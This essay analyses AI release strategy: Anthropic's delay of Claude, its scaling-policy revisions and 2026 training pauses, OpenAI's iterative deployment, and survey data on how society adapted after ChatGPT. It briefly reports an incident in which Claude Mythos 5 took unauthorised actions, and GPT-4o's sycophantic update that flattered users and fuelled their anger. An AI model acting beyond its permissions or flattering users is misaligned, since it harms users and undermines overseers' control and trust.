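Amodei's "few months" is a comparison with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude. If it had done so at the start of September 2022, after some testing, and rivals had reacted as they later did to ChatGPT, the race would have begun 13 weeks earlier than it did.

If OpenAI had never heard of Claude, it might have kept to its plan and introduced a chatbot with GPT-4, which came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On these assumptions, building Claude brought the race forward by 15 weeks, and releasing Claude in September would have brought it forward by 28. Holding Claude back could therefore have gained time, as Amodei says, even if the race would have started later without Anthropic, as his critics say.

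The 13-week gain is close to a best case because it assumes an early Claude would have affected Google and investors as much as ChatGPT did. If Claude had launched with a waiting list rather than opening to everyone, Google might have kept waiting, in which case holding Claude back gained almost nothing.

Anthropic used some of the extra time for safety research, and in December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Hardly anyone else could use the time, because they didn't know they had it. If Anthropic had launched Claude in September and it had alarmed regulators as ChatGPT did, they would also have had 13 more weeks to prepare.

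Suppose that holding Claude back delayed the public's alarm by 13 weeks but delayed some later dangerous capability by only four, Christiano's upper estimate for ChatGPT's effect. Before that capability arrived, society then had 13 more weeks to adapt at its old speed and nine fewer at its new speed after the alarm. The delay left society better prepared only if the new speed was less than 13/9, or about 1.44, times the old one. If ChatGPT raised the speed well above that threshold for long, Anthropic's restraint left society slightly worse prepared, even though the race started later.

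### The delay as a costly signal

Even a delay that gained little time could have shown that Anthropic would give up money for safety, and that might make later agreements easier to reach. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the decision this way. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that damage the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it doesn't follow through. The risk of that damage makes the signals informative, since a careless company can claim to care about safety as easily as a careful one.

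The paper describes four kinds of costly signal. A company can make a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for example on testing facilities. It can accept "installment costs", which fall due later. Or it can spend money up front on something that may earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret. CSET classed the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover.

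CSET compared the delay with the system card OpenAI published alongside GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. CSET thought the system card was a less effective signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. CSET praised Anthropic for showing it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

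However, Anthropic explained the delay too late for it to work as a signal to rivals. OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry in November 2022 if it had known and believed that Anthropic was going to wait, but Anthropic didn't explain its decision until March 2023. CSET thought the signal had gone largely unnoticed because the explanation was hard to find in a long document. News of the delay does seem to have reached people who already worried about AI. Perrigo reports that many of them gave Amodei more credit than Altman because of the delay.

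It is also hard to establish how much the delay cost Anthropic. A reputation for caution helps a company hire and attract some investors, and Jack Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". Roose reported that by February 2023 Anthropic was in talks to raise $300 million. ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund OpenAI's competitors, so Anthropic got back part of what it had given up. A company that expects to profit from restraint may still be sincere, but its restraint is weaker evidence of what it would do if it expected to lose money.

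### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* and was still on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023. Futurism, citing an email that The New York Times saw, reports that Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's handling of data. He then tried to have her removed from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that he set other directors against one another to do it.

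On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, and Toner left. After stepping down, she denied that the board had been trying to stop OpenAI from racing, as people sometimes claim: "[W]e were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023). The paper was one cause of the conflict, and the outcome doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have released ChatGPT.

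Altman's complaint suggests that he took such signals seriously. He evidently thought regulators might care when an OpenAI director praised a competitor's restraint. He also had a point about Toner's position, since few companies would want a director to publish an unfavourable comparison with a rival during a federal investigation.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. By some measures it was the most capable model available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some of Anthropic's supporters were dismayed, because they believed the company had promised not to push the frontier. They understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research but release only weaker ones, and would wait for someone else to go first. Several had got this impression from talking to people at the company. It was also consistent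 with Anthropic's earlier behaviour, since the company had held back the first Claude, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Anthropic's defenders could point out that it had published no such promise. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it must "make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It then added that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Its September 2023 safety policy tied releases to its own safeguards and did not mention whether a rival sold a better model. Some people also argued that listeners had mistaken a description of current plans for a vow. A startup's plans change, and most people outside the AI safety community would expect them to.

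Judging by the documents, Anthropic has the better case. But when many well-informed people come away with the same wrong impression, the company has either encouraged it or failed to correct it, and this one helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about racing. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak had complained that the statement does not discuss anyone's incentives or how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. He thought that everyone involved would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim to resist it needed a much longer justification. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long critique of the company, asks Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

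A purely verbal understanding is also a poor way to restrain a race. OpenAI and Google could not rely on this one when they planned their own launches, and Anthropic still lost trust when it acted as if it did not exist.

### The February 2026 change

Anthropic's one clear promise to stop was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which listed levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By making this commitment, Anthropic was tying its hands, in CSET's sense. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, warned in Perrigo's profile that the process could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

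On 24 February 2026 the company dropped the promise in its old form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

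In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And some of the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for a single company to put in place. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had described the strictest security standard in its scheme as "currently not possible".

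The post also gives the best evidence that one company's example can spread. Within a few months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Holding back Claude had no comparable effect. Adopting a written policy is easier and much cheaper than holding back a product. These policies may not bind the companies very tightly. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that none of the three companies now has a robust commitment against releasing AI that it considers highly dangerous.

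Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, it will match their precautions before going ahead. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind. In this, Anthropic is much like the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who takes as many precautions as its lead allows. The smallest leads are the most dangerous in that model.

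The critics disagree about how much was lost. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saw the change as part of a trend in which companies weaken their commitments as profits grow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought less had been lost, because Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as fraud and ordinary errors. In her view, it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new flexibility with being tied to the mast. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted, so the comparison rather supports the critics.

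Anthropic's argument about rivals applies more strongly to pausing development than to delaying a release. In 2022 it kept studying Claude and training new models without releasing Claude to the public, and less than two years later it had arguably the best model on the market. The delay had not made it lose its place at the frontier or its ability to do safety research. But in 2022 it had about 50 employees and few close competitors. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train and that later models would cost billions. A company with bills of that size has less freedom to wait.

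### Delays without a promise

In June 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that a pause by a single lab would mostly change who leads. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in different countries to stop on the same terms and check on each other, which the company said is difficult because "[t]raining runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). Yet it then slowed down alone at least twice. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In October, Amodei defended the company's record with a list of its safety decisions, which included keeping Mythos from general release for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*).

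On 30 November Amodei announced the longest delay to training so far. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that no incident prompted it. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

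Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this as a pause in general releases, but Anthropic was delaying training. In 2022 it had a finished model that rivals could hear about and fear. This time it postponed making one, announced the delay publicly and gave a date. OpenAI and Google could therefore expect no new generation of Claude from that training run before January. This removed some of the pressure that rumours create, but rivals could also use the six weeks to get ahead.

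*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors rewarded the delay itself, it was not very costly, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution is expensive. The rise may have had other causes, since rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A day earlier, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) had argued that Anthropic meant to race to the most capable AI it could control and then use its lead for safety research, but would probably find that the lead was less than a month. Anthropic's six-week delay is already longer than that, but it came before the stage at which CA23 expects the lead to matter most.

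Amodei's case for staying in front is that other companies copy a leader's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and adds in a footnote that a company in second place can still have some of the same influence. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that trying to lead makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are inadequate. If the influence from second place is nearly as strong, Anthropic gave up rather little when it stopped letting others release first.

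## The argument that society adapts only to AI it can see

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, which kept the public from finding out what a good chatbot could do. OpenAI sees that kind of delay as a drawback. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases one model after another so that society can adjust in steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulation.

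Some of the best arguments for openness come from people who don't work for OpenAI, and in one case from a prominent critic of the company. Together they make a case with five premises:

1. People and institutions change their views about AI through use more than through reports.
2. People can correct mistakes more easily after several small steps than after one large one.
3. Adaptation takes calendar time, so it helps to start earlier.
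4. Wide use reveals failures that a company's own tests miss.
5. Secrecy concentrates power in a few hands and removes outside checks.

If all five hold, a company that keeps a model back may leave society worse prepared even if it slows the race.

### Learning from use

Ilya Sutskever supports the first premise, even though it goes against his own company's plan. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which intended to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, without selling weaker systems along the way. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he could still see the appeal of staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance".

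His reason is that people find future AI very hard to imagine. He compared it to being old and frail, which a young person can try to picture before soon coming back to a reality where it isn't true. He said an essay about AI may be interesting, but seeing an AI do something is "incomparable". He thinks most people who work on AI have the same difficulty. As AI becomes more visibly powerful, he expects governments and the public to want to act, fierce competitors to collaborate on safety, and developers to become "much more paranoid".

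Part of this prediction looks right a year later, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 and discussed shared measures of progress. The pauses fit Sutskever's view that seeing powerful AI changes people's minds. But staff at both companies had been working with unreleased models, so the pauses don't show that the public needs access to them.

Using AI can also teach people the wrong lesson. When the blogger Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), some readers of his site, Astral Codex Ten, commented that the new chatbots had left them less worried. One had told Microsoft's Bing that he had pinned paper to a table with a dagger, and asked whether the table could be made of glass. Bing answered that it could. The reader concluded that AI would take decades to become a threat.

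He was right about Bing, but the mistake was a poor guide to how good the next models would be. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that AI could already outperform the smartest humans in some of the most challenging intellectual competitions, while most of the world still thought of it as chatbots and better search. It called the gap between typical use and actual capability "immense". OpenAI wrote this three years after launching ChatGPT, and it had more reason than any other company to believe that releases keep people informed. Many people seem to form an impression of one model and keep that impression long after the model is out of date.

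Later releases can correct such impressions. Sutskever thinks AI doesn't yet feel powerful because it makes mistakes, and that at some point it will start to feel powerful. If he is right, the premise holds, but the most convincing releases will come when people have little time left to act on them.

A developer could also show a powerful model to people such as legislators and journalists without selling it. Rivals would then learn much less about customer demand, which seems to have alarmed Google more than anything else about ChatGPT. OpenAI tried something like this in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that the company withheld the full model because people might misuse it, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demo. Many academics called its warnings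 overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

The sceptics were right that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. But people would have had the same grounds for suspicion if the model had been dangerous, because they couldn't try it on their own tasks and OpenAI gained from looking impressive. A demonstration probably works best when independent testers run it, but even then it would reach far fewer people than a free product.

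### Small steps

OpenAI's case for small steps depends on its view that AI progresses gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump have to practise for it by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. It has since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

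Patel gave a better argument for this than OpenAI did. He told Sutskever that he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

The comparison works because a single plane crash doesn't end aviation. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that nobody should run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. The essay also points out that "continuous" progress can still be fast. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. Even smooth progress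 could be too fast for anyone to correct mistakes along the way.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that AI progress is smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he lists several OpenAI models that he thinks may have been jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He expects more jumps, and fears that safety methods will stop working just when failures become much more dangerous. He still supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers also use it to work out when to stop. He thinks developers can be bolder with models they host themselves, because they can switch those off.

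OpenAI may change too much between releases, or leave too little time between them. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI was doing this. Alexander argued that a company that really wanted society to adjust would wait after each release until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next model. ChatGPT, the new Bing and GPT-4 all came out within 15 weeks.

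One of Alexander's readers objected that society hasn't fully adapted to cars or sugar either, so full adaptation is an odd standard for AI. That is fair, but a developer could adopt a weaker rule, such as waiting until it understands the most serious problems with its last model.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was involved in the GPT-2 decision and says the company has its history wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which he considers entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He says none of the caution came from expecting a sudden jump. He worries that if OpenAI treats that caution as a mistake, it will demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back, and otherwise "just keep shipping".

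### An earlier start

Legislatures, schools and employers can't adapt in a few weeks, however good their information. A release that alerts them two years earlier gives them two more years to prepare, unless it also makes the danger arrive sooner.

Alexander complains that public releases do speed up the race. In his phrase, even harmless chatbots "burn timeline". He pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site, where the expected date for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year. Safety researchers seemed to have eight years left instead of twenty, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. If AI companies had removed twelve of the twenty years, society would have to adapt 2.5 times as fast to be equally prepared (20/8 = 2.5). One of his readers doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months. If that reader was right, adapting about 5%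 faster would be enough.

The forecasts can't show who is right, because forecasters shorten their estimates both when AI development speeds up and when they learn that AI was already closer than they had thought. If the second reason explains most of the change, the danger was always going to arrive in about 2031, and people learned this from the launches with eight years left to prepare. Alexander's figures would then support OpenAI's argument.

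Alexander also guessed at some longer arguments behind OpenAI's position. One is that a careful company should hurry now to build a lead that lets it slow down just before dangerous systems arrive. Christiano also expected safety research to be most useful at that point. Another is that the world might unite after a frightening accident, such as an AI killing a few people with a drone, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

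He was sceptical of both. Companies had not kept their leads, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. He concluded that OpenAI had only "moved everyone forward together". But how quickly rivals caught up doesn't show how much OpenAI accelerated them. It accelerated them a lot if they were copying it, but made little difference if they were already close behind.

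Before any of these launches, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness probably speeds up AI research and leaves less time to prepare. Safety researchers might fall further behind, because they already shared most of their work and had less to gain from more openness. Better institutions and international coordination also take time to develop. However, he thought that a little more openness would speed up AI development only modestly, and he worried more about its effect on competition.

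OpenAI now accepts that an early start may not be enough. It wrote in a November 2025 statement that if superintelligence spreads at unprecedented speed, society may not be able to adapt in the "normal way", and typical regulation may not help much either. It also wants an international mechanism for slowing frontier development when necessary, so that society's resilience can keep pace.

### Failures that tests miss

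In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version beforehand had liked it. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday early use had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

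Two days of wide use had revealed what OpenAI's tests had missed. The company says it also realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. It probably could not have learned this from laboratory tests.

But OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy earlier. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because the trial users were happy. It had also discussed the risk for some time without adding a test for sycophancy to its release process. The trial shows that testing with real users doesn't always reveal a problem, since people may well give flattery a thumbs-up. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thinks this may have contributed to the fault.

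OpenAI could also reverse the update in about a day because it ran the model on its own computers, but it could not have undone an attack that a user had planned with the model's help. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this.

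Developers can now get some of the same information before a launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to see how it responds. The researchers tested the method on GPT-5.4, looking at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. It correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

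This weakens the case for releasing a model to find out what is wrong with it, but the method depends on earlier releases. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations between people and its GPT-5 models. A company that had never released a model would have no conversations to replay. Old conversations also leave out uses nobody has thought of yet, so the method will probably work worst when a model can do something new.

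### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to hide AGI for longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down, and because fewer employees will need to know as AI does more of the research.

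A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that this group wrongly believes to be safe. If the AI were safe, the same people would control it and might be tempted to use it to stay in power.

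He no longer thinks secrecy would slow rivals much, because he expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. China would probably find out through spying. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

This is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument. American companies probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Google clearly wasn't racing as hard as it could before ChatGPT, and neither was Anthropic when it postponed training by six weeks in November 2026. His claim is more convincing for governments, and for companies after a race has begun, than it would have been for companies in 2022.

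His proposals also stop short of a public release. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results, explain publicly why they think their systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He opposes publishing the weights. A company could do all of this without selling anything, so his argument supports disclosing what a model can do and only indirectly supports launching it as a product.

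Bostrom had separated kinds of openness in a similar way. The table summarises his judgements.

| What a developer shares | Effect on preparation and safety | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Research and source code | Helps outsiders work on safety, but adds little to general foresight | Makes it closer |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Helps governments and society plan | May make it closer |
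| Safety techniques | Clearly good | Little, if nothing else leaks |
| Goals, plans and governance | Helps outsiders supervise the project | May ease it by building trust |

Bostrom suggests that outsiders might help safety more than they help capabilities, because they are useful mainly where insiders are most likely to be wrong. Developers get regular, objective feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

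He also makes the best argument on the other side. If a working AI needs six more months of work before it is safe, the leader in a close race would have to give up its lead to do that work. The more rivals near the frontier, the more likely that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. Kokotajlo fears that a small group will monopolise AI. Openness makes that harder, but it does so by creating more competitors.

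Bostrom suggests that developers could ease the conflict by sharing early research and becoming more secretive later. Early research will probably have spread to everyone by the time AI becomes dangerous, so sharing it may do little harm. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons for openness.

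Bostrom did not consider that a product launch also reveals customer demand, so ChatGPT's effect on competition may have been larger than his analysis implies.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. It gives companies a way to combine openness with delay. Toner argues that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments therefore can't keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands forever without very invasive controls, but they may be able to do so for long enough to prepare.

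Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the date when everyone has the capability, and researchers can get better at predicting which capabilities are coming, so that people start preparing sooner. Delay is much less useful if the people who need to prepare don't know about the danger.

Suppose a company builds a model that could help a novice attack the power grid. Anyone will be able to download a similar model eight months later, but electricity companies need ten months to fix their systems. The figures are invented, although eight months matches the lag Ee and Kraprayoon estimate for open-weight models.

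| What the developer does | Electricity companies learn of the danger | Attackers get the capability | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing for six months | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Releases the model at once, and its safeguards fail | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |
| Releases the model at once, its safeguards hold, and rivals speed up by a month | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months |
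| Announces the capability at once but restricts access | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| Gives three months' warning, then restricts access | Three months before month 0 | Month 8 | 11 months |

For a model that could do serious harm, the best policy is to disclose its capabilities as early as possible and widen access slowly, because only early warning leaves society enough time to prepare. Secrecy wastes most of that time, and a public release leaves none if the model's safeguards fail. The choice is different for a model that can't do much harm, because users lose something by waiting and attackers gain little from a release.

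An announcement might speed up rivals, as a release does, and electricity companies might not believe it. But people can learn of a danger without a product launch. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported from its own tests that its models were close to being able to do this. She suggested that governments prepare by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines.

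Toner doesn't expect the approach to work in every case. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats could also arrive at once. The buffer is a way to handle people who misuse AI, and she is much less hopeful that society could adapt to losing control of an AI more capable than society itself.

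### The seller's interest

OpenAI earns money from the releases that it says help society adapt. Alexander compared its 2023 statement to an oil company that keeps pumping oil but promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The MIRI essay compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan that the 2025 account felt like "marketing".

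One of Alexander's readers thought the oil comparison was unfair, because burning oil does harm today, whereas OpenAI's chatbots could not destroy the world. A company can release harmless models now and plan to be careful with dangerous ones later without contradicting itself. Alexander would reply that releasing harmless models still uses up time. A profit motive does not make the argument wrong either. Kokotajlo defends openness while criticising OpenAI, and Sutskever was leading a company with nothing to sell when he came to favour gradual release.

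The motive matters more for how OpenAI applies the argument. Several of the premises imply that a company should sometimes delay a release, for instance until people understand the last model or defenders have finished their repairs. Conjecture's warning about motives applies here, because a company that earns money from releases will tend to find reasons not to wait. OpenAI does say it may limit some future models to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies an AI has developed and keep the AI itself private.

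Alexander proposed that OpenAI say in advance what would make it change course. OpenAI partly does this in its 2023 statement, where it says it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, and lists "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of those harms. But it gives no measure of acceleration and no threshold, so it would have to decide for itself when the harms outweighed the benefits.

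## How far society adapted after ChatGPT

ChatGPT has been public for four years, long enough to check whether people adapted as OpenAI says they do when it releases models in steps. A response counts in the launch's favour only if ChatGPT caused it or brought it forward, and only if it reduced the harm from AI or increased the benefit. A panic in schools or a fall in demand for some kind of worker shows that AI disrupted people's lives, but doesn't show that anyone was better prepared afterwards.

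### Public concern

Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed Americans on 12–18 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and asked the same questions again around the start of August 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also from Pew, continues the series to June 2026. The table shows the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

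| Survey | All adults | Adults under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Concern hardly changed in the year before December 2022 and rose by 14 points in the eight months after it. People who answered in December had known about ChatGPT for at most two and a half weeks, so their answers are close to a pre-launch baseline. ChatGPT probably caused a good part of the rise. But GPT-4, the new Bing's strange behaviour and a series of public warnings from AI researchers came in the same eight months, and the survey can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

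Awareness grew less than concern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI went from 26% to 33%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. By June 2025, 95% had heard at least a little, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Fox News reports that concern rose 16 points among those who had heard a lot, so growing awareness can't fully explain the increase.

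Overall concern stayed almost flat for three years after August 2023, while AI improved greatly and many more people used it. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If people learn about AI mainly by using it, they don't seem to have become more worried as a result, except for adults under 30, whose concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026.

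Young adults may have learned from using AI that it could threaten their jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, found that people whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs to it, as were early-career workers. But young people were also looking for jobs while the news was full of stories about AI replacing entry-level workers, so they could have become worried without using a chatbot.

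Access to AI doesn't explain differences in concern between countries very well either. Pew polled 25 countries, and in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half in the United States (Jungco, 2025, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*). Yet people in most of those countries could use the same chatbots.

Worry is a weak form of adaptation. In 2023, 63% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have little or no effect on their own jobs, according to TechNewsWorld. People who worry about AI in general but expect their own jobs to stay the same have little reason to learn a new skill or press an employer for a plan. Pew found that 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

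### Researchers' forecasts

AI researchers' forecasts changed a great deal after ChatGPT came out, even though they could read about language models long before then and so should have learned less from the launch than the public did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the survey in autumn 2023 and repeated many questions from 2016 and 2022. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

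The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The date had been 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey, from late 2019, that also gave 2060. Researchers had therefore barely changed their combined date during several years of rapid progress, including the publication of GPT-3 in 2020, before it moved 13 years earlier in 14 months.

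This is some of the best evidence that people learn things from launches that they don't learn from papers. The evidence isn't specific to ChatGPT, because GPT-4, Bard and the first two public versions of Claude came out in the same months. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the year when the chance would reach 50%, the answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the chance of success by fixed years, the answer was 34 years. But even 34 years is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the wording doesn't explain the change.

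Researchers revised their views about particular skills much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of the tasks they moved later. ChatGPT and its successors seem to have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their opinion of what it would do next.

The median researcher also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% in both years. About 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. Preparing for a danger ought to seem more urgent if it is just as likely but 13 years closer, but there is little sign that most researchers drew this conclusion.

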